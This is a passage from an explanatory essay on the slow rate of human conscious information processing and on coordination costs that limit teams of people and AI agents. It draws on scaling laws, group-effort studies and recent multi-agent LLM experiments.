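That figure treats every position as an independent choice. A shoulder is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most of those bits are predictable. Zheng and Meister also leave out variation that makes no difference to the task, such as whether a typist holds a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds. This rule gives consistent answers for typing and Tetris, but it needs a task with a clear criterion for success. Zheng and Meister admit that throughput would be hard to define for dancing or dreaming.

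The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate ignores the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists argue in a published comment that most neurons in the central nervous system take part in this control and that it accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

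Meister concedes that the tasks involve mostly conscious processing. In an interview with Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, he says that much faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he knows of no example. As a possible example, his paper with Zheng considers kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if a kitten learned the new range of angles perfectly, narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 would provide about two bits of information. But this example concerns what a brain learns from its surroundings, so it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about balance and walking.

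That dispute matters less for people who work with machines, because writing a request and understanding a report are deliberate acts, and both sides agree that those are slow. An engineer's spinal cord may process thousands of bits per second while she walks to her desk, but she doesn't use that processing to tell an AI agent what to build.

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because people take in information about as slowly as they act on it. The cube champion spent 5.5 seconds looking and about seven turning, and he would have needed far less time to look if his hands had been the main constraint. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for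 the capacity of cognitive control, the selecting and prioritising of information. They varied how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long people saw them, then calculated the capacity from the accuracy of the answers.

### Speaking and reading

Dictation is about a third faster than fast typing and three times as fast as average typing. At one bit per character, a lecturer who speaks 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits per second. Recordings in 17 languages give a higher rate, about 39 bits per second, because that count includes much of the redundancy that Shannon's estimate removes. The rate is similar in all 17 languages because speakers of fast languages pack less information into each syllable.

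According to Xie and Alanwar, a typical adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which is about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's estimate is higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, which would be 340 to 540 words a minute. They base it on eye movements, with each pause of the eyes lasting 200 to 250 milliseconds and covering seven to nine letters. Speed readers reach 700 words a minute but understand less.

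By these counts, an average person reads nearly five times as fast as they type. But the single chip in the earlier example, serving one user at 48 tokens a second, writes about 2,200 words a minute, nine times as fast as its user can read.

### Why more electrodes may not help

Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to connect people to computers more quickly. In 2018 he said that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

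Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a brain interface could improve greatly without speeding up communication much. The electrodes determine how much brain activity the interface can record, and the decoder determines how many distinct brain states it can recognise in that recording, but the person must still form an intention, choose it over the alternatives and confirm it. An implant with 1,000 electrodes that each took 20,000 ten-bit samples a second would produce 200 million bits per second. If its user could confirm two choices a second, each from 32 equally likely options, they would still communicate at only 10 bits per second.

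Paralysed people have much more to gain, because an implant bypasses an injury. An implant described in 2021 turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another, described in 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about 5 bits per second and half the rate of a fast typist. Interfaces that need no surgery can be slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, measured 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for the Brainfingers device and 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary mouse. Brainfingers is a headband, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best implants can do. None of these devices has reached a fast typist's speed, so they could improve a lot before the user's thinking becomes the main constraint.

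Better prediction can also increase the number of words per second. If the decoder correctly guesses the rest of a sentence, the user only has to approve it. The number of bits per second need not rise, because words that a machine can predict carry little information from the user.

A system that acted on whatever it detected, without waiting for confirmation, would be faster, but it would sometimes send messages that its user had decided against. Jiang warns that brains prepare many words that people never say and many movements that they cancel.

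These findings don't prove that 10 bits per second is a permanent limit. Jiang notes that the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and that the brain may form plans faster than they show. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit on conscious thought, and that nobody knows why the limit exists.

### How much work an exchange can start

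If people can't communicate much faster, they can still try to get more work out of each message. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a ratio for measuring this:

leverage = human work replaced ÷ (time planning + time answering the agent's questions + time reviewing)

Leverage is the number of hours of work an agent does divided by the number of hours its user spends on the task. If an agent does 35 hours of work and its user spends one hour, the leverage is 35.

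Loosmore assumes that every task requires a certain amount of information to pass between person and agent. A user who says too little at the start will pay for it later, when the agent asks questions or the review turns up mistakes. Information also flows at different speeds in the two directions, so the time for an exchange is

time = bits from the person ÷ rate in + bits from the agent ÷ rate out

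Suppose a person gives an agent 18,000 bits of instructions at 10 bits per second and reads 6,000 bits of output at 20 bits per second. The person spends 30 minutes giving instructions and five minutes reading. If the agent replaces 35 hours of work, each minute of the person's time replaces 60 minutes of work. Doubling the instruction rate would raise that to 105 minutes, while doubling the reading rate would raise it to only about 65.

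| | Instructing | Reading | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 30 min | 5 min | 60 |
| Reading twice as fast | 30 min | 2.5 min | 65 |
| Instructing twice as fast | 15 min | 5 min | 105 |

Loosmore thinks the rate at which people take in information from machines has more room to improve, because a good diagram can convey "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than prose. Zheng and Meister's evidence makes that doubtful. A screen can display billions of bits per second, but in the fastest perceptual task that Zheng and Meister list, people process only 30 to 50. A good chart may still save time by helping readers find the few details that matter.

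Agents can also remember earlier conversations, which raises the amount of meaning in each new message. In Loosmore's ideal case, an agent with perfect memory never has to ask a question, and automatic checks replace human review. The user would still have to supply whatever is new about the task, so leverage has a ceiling:

highest leverage = human work replaced × rate in ÷ bits that are new

If the same task contained only 1,000 new bits, the user could convey them in 100 seconds, and leverage would reach 1,260.

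That ceiling applies to a task done once. An agent that repeats the task every week for a year does 52 times as much work from the same 100 seconds of instruction, unless its surroundings change and the instructions need updating. Loosmore has not measured any of these quantities, and lists measuring the new information in a task as an open problem. Assuming that review time can fall to zero also leaves out the effort of judging whether the work is right.

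### Eight billion people and one company's tokens

About 8.2 billion people at 10 bits per second each produce

8.2 × 10⁹ × 10 = 8.2 × 10¹⁰ bits per second

or roughly 10 gigabytes per second. If everyone sleeps for eight hours a day, the average falls to about 5.5 × 10¹⁰. One H100 chip reads more than 300 times as much data from its memory every second, although most of that data isn't new information in Shannon's sense.

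By the earlier estimate, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could perform 1.6 × 10²² operations per second at top speed. That is about 200 billion operations for every bit that humanity could supply. This ratio rises whenever companies add chips faster than the population grows.

Reading gives a more direct comparison. Someone who reads 238 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 114,000 words, or 152,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word each. Google said in its *Q4 earnings call*, early in 2026, that its models processed more than 10 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to them. Reading a day's worth of those tokens would take 95 million people eight hours. By late October the figure was nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40 per cent in three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A day's worth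 at that rate would take 300 million people eight hours to read.

These totals overstate how much there is to read. "Processed" tokens include the text that models take in as well as what they write, and a model may go through the same long document many times. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such figures mainly reflect computing effort rather than use. If a tenth of the tokens were new text, 30 million full-time readers could keep up with the new text from this part of Google's business.

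If all 8.2 billion people read full time, they could therefore still read all of these tokens. At 40 per cent growth every three months, the tokens would exceed that reading capacity after about two and a half years, or after about four if only a tenth were new text. Growth may well slow, but that would only delay the point at which people could no longer read everything.

### Months of work from one sentence

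People don't have to direct every step of a machine's work or read every word it produces. A 20-word request takes ten seconds to type at 120 words a minute, and an agent could in principle work on it for months. The speed at which people type and read therefore limits how many of the choices involved they make themselves, but it doesn't cap total cognitive activity.

The analyst with 100 agents could type at most 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, typing at 10 bits per second without taking breaks or reading anything. Divided among 400 reports, that is 720 bits each, or about 144 words of instruction. With 200 agents and 800 reports, each report would get about 72 words. If her firm produced a million reports a day, she could give each one less than a third of a bit, which isn't enough for a yes-or-no decision.

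Suppose she instead writes one 20-word instruction, containing about 100 bits, and the agents produce ten million characters over the next three months. At one bit per character, their output contains ten million bits, of which she supplied one in every 100,000. The rest came from the model's training, the documents it found and chance.

For some tasks, it doesn't matter how slowly people direct and read machines. A request to find the prime factors of a large number is short, but it fully determines the answer, and the person who asked won't care how the machine found it. But a request to plan a new town leaves thousands of questions open. The planners may have strong views on where the school should go, and the machine has to guess these unless told.

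An agent that knew its user well would guess better, but it would first have to get that information about her. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than four gigabytes. At the same rate, she could deliberately tell a machine no more than that in her lifetime. That is plenty for planning one town, but the limit stays the same when the machine plans a thousand more.

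Machines can also get information from their surroundings. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a minimum rate at which a controller needs information to hold a noisy system in a chosen state. One of its examples is a bit that flips at random. If the bit is a switch that flips about once a second, and someone wants it on 70 per cent of the time, the controller must remove about half a bit of uncertainty per second. A person working at 10 bits per second could manage about 20 such switches by hand. An automatic controller can manage a million because it gets its information from the switches themselves, and the person only has to specify the 70 per cent target once.

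Much of what an agent does during those three months could work the same way, with a person setting a target and the machine adjusting its own work to meet it. But the person has to know that a target is needed. If nobody thinks to tell the town-planning agent how far children should have to walk to school, it will choose a distance anyway.

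## Why output grows more slowly than the number of thinkers

A firm could put a thousand agents on its town plan instead of one, but the plan wouldn't be ready a thousand times sooner. Some steps have to wait for others, the agents have to keep each other informed, and several may do the same work. These losses make up the coordination cost, which is the time, computation and error added by dividing work among several thinkers and combining their results. Engineers and statisticians have a formula for each of these losses.

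### Steps that have to wait

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours. Any number of people can share 95 of those hours, but the other five consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. With N workers, the job takes 5 + 95/N hours. Ten workers finish in 14.5 hours and 100 in just under six, but no number of workers can finish in less than five. If p is the share of the work that people can divide equally, then

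speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of the work can be divided among workers (p = 0.95), the speed-up can never exceed 20. Nineteen workers achieve a speed-up of 10, but increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 raises it only from 16.8 to 19.6.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equation. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors. He estimated that 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which had to happen in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He calculated that housekeeping alone would limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of one. He concluded that work on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by almost as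 much.

### Larger problems for larger groups

Twenty-one years later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and sequential steps took up 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for shares like these, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

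The group had made the problems bigger. Gustafson pointed out that people with a more powerful computer seldom run the same problem faster. They choose a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before. Loading the program takes the same time whatever the size of the grid, so only the divisible part of the work grows. If s is the sequential share of the running time on the large machine, then

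scaled speed-up = s + (1 − s)N

With s = 0.05 and 1,000 processors, the result is 950, compared with less than 20 under Amdahl's law.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical, and a quick calculation supports him. Sequential steps that take up 5 per cent of the time on 1,000 processors would take up about 0.005 per cent if a single processor did the same enlarged job. With that share, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of about 950, as Gustafson's does. Gustafson's group had reduced the sequential share by adding a great deal of parallel work, without removing any sequential work.

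Whether a thousand researchers are worth 20 or 950 therefore depends on what people want from them. Amdahl's answer applies to a patient waiting for one drug, because extra chemists can't start the next experiment until they know how the last one turned out. A government that wants a thousand drugs can get something closer to Gustafson's answer, which is also usually the better guide to total cognitive activity, since that counts the work on every problem.

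But his version requires the sequential part to stay the same size as the job grows. If each new piece of work brings its own 5 per cent that has to pass through the same person, the limit of 20 applies again, however large the job. The analyst with 100 agents has this problem because she must open every report she wants to check. Each agent writes four reports a day and she can check 20, so she can keep up with five agents. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes the same mismatch in scientific research, where AI produces claims faster than experts can evaluate them.

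### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Under Amdahl's law, an extra worker never does any harm. Real groups can get less done as they grow, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows with the square of the group's size. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, includes this effect in a formula called the Universal Scalability Law:

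output relative to one worker = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α measures the loss from sequential steps and queueing for shared resources, and β measures the loss from exchanges between pairs of workers. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with α as the sequential share. If β is above zero, output peaks when the number of workers, N, reaches √((1 − α)/β) and then falls. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, the peak comes at about 97 workers.

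| Workers | Output without communication costs | Output with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 300 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 9,500 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, 9,500 workers get as much done as one worker alone.

Those values are only illustrations, but engineers can measure α and β for a real system. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, fitted the formula to tests of WebSphere, a program that runs business websites, and found α = 0.18 and β = 0.00047. With those values, the system does the most work with about 42 users at once, but that is only about 4.5 times as much as it does for one. Holtman and Gunther consider this sort of decline normal for software. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the same curves to groups of robots and argues that researchers have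 neglected what happens beyond the peak.

But the formula describes a bad case. Gunther derives it from a factory in which all the machines break down at once and queue for one repairman, who takes longer on each repair when more machines are waiting. A group whose members need help at different times should do better.

Managers can also restrict who talks to whom. If one person in a group of 100 coordinates and the others deal only with that person, the group needs 99 links instead of 4,950. But the others may have to wait for the coordinator, so part of the slowdown moves from β to α.

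### Late projects and specialised workers

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Gunther compares his communication term, which applies to processors, to Brooks's rule about people.

Training also reduces the gain from adding people. Suppose five programmers have 30 person-weeks of work left, which will take them six weeks. Their manager hires five more, who need four weeks of training, and the training takes up half of the original programmers' time. In those four weeks, the original five complete only ten person-weeks of work. All ten programmers then do the remaining 20 in two weeks, so the project still takes six weeks. Any time they spend dividing up the work again or holding larger meetings makes the project finish later than it would have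 without the recruits.

If the project had 60 person-weeks left, the same recruits would cut the remaining time from 12 weeks to nine. Brooks's rule is about projects that are nearly out of time, so it doesn't imply that large teams are always slower. He favoured small "surgical teams", in which specialists support one lead programmer. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) organised AI agents in a similar way.

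The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the point to whole economies in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). They argued that the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market, which Adam Smith had identified as the limit. In a larger team, each member can concentrate on a narrower task, which raises output per person, but the team costs more to coordinate. The best size is where the gain from one more specialist equals the extra coordination cost.

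Suppose specialisation lets each member of a team of n people produce 10√n units a day, but coordination uses up n of those units. A person working alone nets 9 units, each member of a team of 25 nets 25, and each member of a team of 100 nets nothing. Net output per member is highest in a team of 25. If new knowledge doubles the gain from specialising, the best size rises to 100. Halving the loss to coordination also raises it to 100. Becker and Murphy likewise expected specialisation to increase as knowledge grew. In their account, coordination costs determine how large a team should be at a given time but don't impose a permanent ceiling.

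### A hundred opinions that count as two

Even a group that spends no time on meetings can waste effort when its members duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 analysts estimate a company's sales after reading the same mistaken trade report. Averaging their estimates removes most of their individual errors, but not the error they all took from the report.

The correlation between two analysts' errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of N unrelated estimates has a variance of v/N. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

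v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Setting this equal to v/M, the variance for M independent thinkers, gives the effective team size:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten analysts count as 1.8 and 100 count as 1.98. No group can count as more than 1/ρ, which is two in this case and ten when the correlation is 0.1.

Lynn and Gabler note that the survey statistician Leslie Kish used this correction in 1965. He used it because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so 20 interviews in one street provide less information than 20 across a city. A derivation in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) shows that the average correlation is enough when some pairs are more alike than others.

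Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of independent thinkers in a large group. If each of the analyst's 400 reports counts as one thinker, a correlation of about 0.023 makes them equivalent to 40 independent ones, and adding more reports at the same correlation could never raise that number above 44.

The limit applies only when everyone is working on the same question. A hundred translators who all misunderstand the same idiom can still translate as many books as a hundred independent translators, but their agreement about the idiom is very weak evidence that they are right.

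Kish's formula is Amdahl's law with the correlation ρ in place of the sequential share. If a group can't produce more than 20 people's worth of results, 5 per cent of its work may have to be done in sequence, or its members' errors may have a correlation of 0.05. Total output is the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires examining how the group divides its work and how its members' errors are related.

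### Pulling on a rope

In the 1880s, in one of the oldest measurements of group work, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people could push and pull a load, alone and in groups. According to figures published in 1927, each person pulled 93 per cent as hard in a pair as alone, 85 per cent as hard in a group of three and only 49 per cent as hard in a group of eight. Eight people together therefore pulled about as hard as four people separately. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, found his original article, in which he blamed mainly poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could also play a part.

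In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues separated the two causes. They first had 17 groups of six students pull on a rope attached to a strain gauge. Each person's pull fell to 91 per cent of its solo level in pairs and 82 per cent in trios, slightly below Ringelmann's figures. It then almost levelled off, reaching 78 per cent in groups of six, whereas Ringelmann's figures had kept falling as groups grew.

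In a second experiment, each student wore a blindfold and stood at the front of the rope, with the experimenters' assistants behind him. The assistants grunted and swayed the rope but did not pull. A student who believed he was in a group of six pulled at 86 per cent of his solo strength, although he had nobody to coordinate with. Reduced effort therefore seems to account for about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost in real groups of six, and poor coordination for the other eight.

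None of the three formulas has a term for people who try less hard in a group, but they can still fit data from such groups. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) fitted Kish's formula to several studies of human groups and got correlations of 0.02 to 0.35, with 0.12 for Ringelmann's rope pullers. Pulling a rope involves no opinions that could be correlated, so the 0.12 measures how much force the group lost but doesn't explain why. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the comparison a structural analogy.

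### One person and one machine

The smallest mixed team is one person working with one AI system. If the two were equally good and made unrelated errors, they would count as two independent thinkers. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that both may rely on the same literature, datasets and assumptions, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.3 independent thinkers.

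A pair can do worse than its better partner alone. Suppose the machine's estimates are typically off by 1 and the person's by 2, with unrelated errors. A simple average of their answers is typically off by 1.12, which is worse than the machine alone. Giving the machine's answer 80 per cent of the weight reduces the error to 0.89. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person's answer is zero.

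Experiments suggest that people and AI often combine their answers badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23. Working together helped when the person was the better partner and hurt when the AI was. Pairs did worse than the better partner mainly on decisions, and tended to do better when they created something, such as a piece of writing.

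Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. A much larger update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, still found a loss. It covered 420 papers, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, so the loss may not have grown.

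The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents did the searching and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison also puts the pairs at a disadvantage. Picking whichever partner scored higher in an experiment tends to overstate that partner's ability, because luck contributes to any high score. In practice, people also have to decide how to work before they know which partner is better.

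Some of the experiments collected in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggest how human-AI pairs make mistakes. Radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when what they took for an AI system gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read CVs less carefully and made poorer choices than recruiters with a deliberately worse one. Rather like the blindfolded students, those with the better assistant put in less effort because they thought they had strong help. In another study, people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

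In the 2026 update, pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task outperformed people working alone by a wider margin than other pairs did, and also compared better with the stronger partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The finding fits the arithmetic, because partners who do different parts don't have to average their answers.

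### Workers that can be copied

Most of the evidence on groups is about people, who need training and have to explain things to each other in words. The argument that digital workers could avoid this training and explanation depends on three of their properties.

1. A copy of a trained AI model knows everything the original knows, so a new worker needs no training.
2. Copies can read from and write to the same memory, so a worker doesn't have to ask a colleague what has already happened.
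3. Copies can exchange internal states, the numbers that a network computes as it works, instead of putting their results into words.

Conclusion: groups of digital workers can keep growing productively far beyond the size at which human groups stall.

Copying would remove the training problem in Brooks's rule. If the manager with 30 person-weeks of work left could copy five programmers who already knew the project, all ten would finish in three weeks instead of six. The copies would also share the same vocabulary and habits, which should prevent some misunderstandings.

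Shared memory is a more mixed benefit. Holtman and Gunther class read-only searches as work that can grow without loss, but put updates to shared records in their worst category. A thousand agents can read the same building regulations at once, but if they all edit one street map, they have to take turns and keep track of each other's latest changes. In an early example of this overhead, Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and do only 1.8 times the work.

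AI models could save the most communication time by exchanging internal states, since speech and writing carry only tens of bits per second. This works best between copies of one model, because different models encode information differently.

| Property | Sequential steps (α) | Communication (β) | Duplication (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | No direct effect once everyone is trained | Lower, through shared habits | Higher, because copies make the same mistakes |
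| Shared memory | Shorter handovers, but queues to make changes | Fewer messages, but records must stay consistent | Less repeated work, but errors spread |
| Exchange of internal states | Shorter handovers | Much lower | Probably higher, as members come to agree |

More efficient communication alone wouldn't help much in the earlier example. If β were a thousand times smaller, the best group size would rise from 97 to about 3,100, but peak output would rise only from 14.4 to 19.8, because sequential steps would still limit it to 20. Cutting those steps from 5 per cent of the work to 0.5 per cent, with β unchanged, would raise the peak to about 40 with 100 workers.

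None of the three properties lets a worker start a step before the previous one has produced its result. Faster machines can shorten steps that consist of thinking, but not the wait for a cell culture to grow. The time it takes to fetch weights and move data between chips also limits how fast a single model can think.

Duplication is the largest gap in the argument, because copying models makes duplication worse. A thousand copies that start from the same information will tend to misread a contract in the same way, and sharing a memory makes them even less likely to notice. Their owner can give them different documents or methods, or mix models from different developers, which Bertalanič and Fortuna found reduces the overlap. But different models can't easily exchange internal states, so a firm that wants independent opinions has to give up some of the easy communication between copies.

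## Experiments with growing teams of AI agents

If copied workers could avoid most of the coordination problems that hold human groups back, several AI agents should do better than one, and a large team should do better than a small one. Since late 2025, researchers have tested this with teams of up to 32 agents. Some teams scored nearly twice as high as a single agent, and others scored less than a third as high.

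### One budget, five arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results. The members of a decentralised team debated until they agreed, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

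All five arrangements had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the same amount of computation that a single agent had to itself.

| Task set | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | +57% to +81% |
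| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | −11% to +6% |

The changes are relative. The largest gain, 80.8 per cent for centralised teams in financial analysis, was a rise from 35 to 63 per cent of tasks. The largest loss, 70.0 per cent for independent teams in Minecraft, was a fall from 57 to 17 per cent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

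The agents' transcripts help to explain the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

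### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This rule matched the results in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, but it has exceptions elsewhere. For example, single agents completed 63 per cent of the office tasks, and decentralised teams still did 6 per cent better.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. They calculate the threshold by dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first could easily be zero. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when one agent already does well isn't significant once they correct for testing many terms, or once they allow for having only six task sets. The term that passes both checks shows only that scores are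 higher on tasks where single agents also do well.

The full regression has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A version with four parameters, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full regression is better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

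In the experiment's best-known result, independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams, whose orchestrators checked the work, only 4.4-fold. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Single agents failed on 53 per cent of tasks overall, independent teams on 63 per cent and centralised teams on 54 per cent. Central checking seems to have prevented some failures, but the two kinds of team differed far less in failure rate than in error amplification.

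The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems per combination, so each score could be off by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, which is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets and nearly equal success rates.

The main experiment used teams of at most four agents. In a smaller trial with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Because the computation budget was fixed, the results apply more to a firm deciding how to use a given amount of computation than to one that buys more for each new agent.

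### Thirty agents in a debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna let each agent use its own tokens and measured how much the answers overlapped. They had up to 30 copies of one model answer the same question. In the first round, each agent answered alone. In the next two rounds, each agent saw the others' answers and could revise its own.

Their formula for the effective team size, divided by the number of agents N, is

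R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

This is Kish's formula with a correlation that can change as the team grows. The constant c measures how much the agents' answers overlap, and β measures how quickly that overlap shrinks as agents are added. If β is 0, the overlap stays constant and the effective team size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents. If β is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents.

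| Type of growth | c | β | 30 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.57 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Slow growth | 0.34 | 0.25 | 5.8 | 16 |
| Proportional growth | 0.34 | 1 | 23 | 746 |

The values in the top two rows are close to those Bertalanič and Fortuna found for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems. When every agent saw all the others' answers, the effective team size levelled off at about 1.8. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, a team of 30 had an effective size of about six. On two multiple-choice tests, the effective size of debating teams levelled off at about 1.2. No team's effective size came close to the values in the bottom row.

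A placebo test suggests that the agents gained little from one another's arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some agents answers to unrelated questions and told others to reconsider their own work. On GSM-Hard, the effective team size was almost the same in both groups. Accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent whether the agents debated or revised alone, so the benefit came from reconsidering their answers. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent as revising alone.

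An effective size of 1.2 is not as bad as it sounds, because the main measure counts how varied the answers are, so 30 agents that all give the correct answer count as one. A question with four options also can't produce an effective size above four, however many agents answer it. But Bertalanič and Fortuna separately measured whether the agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and on GSM-Hard that measure also reached a ceiling under every condition.

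Qwen-only debating teams, whose answers overlapped the most, had a ceiling of 1.2 on the multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on GSM-Hard. Mixing three model families, Qwen, Llama and Ministral, raised the ceiling to about 1.8 or 1.9 on the multiple-choice tests and 2.9 on GSM-Hard. On GPQA, one of the multiple-choice tests, a Llama-only team also had a ceiling of about 1.8, so switching from Qwen to Llama would have raised the ceiling as much as mixing all three families.

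Most of the models in the study had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The only commercial model tested, a light version of Gemini, had ceilings of 1.1 and 1.2. Within this range, when Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to teams of two, three and five, it predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent. A firm could therefore use a small trial to estimate the effective size of a large team before paying for one.

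### When every agent reads everything

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight agents in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents took turns writing for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written so far, and then the first agent gave the final answer. The researchers used small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy fell as the team grew with the small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), but with the large ones (70 or 72 billion) it often rose to a peak and then fell.

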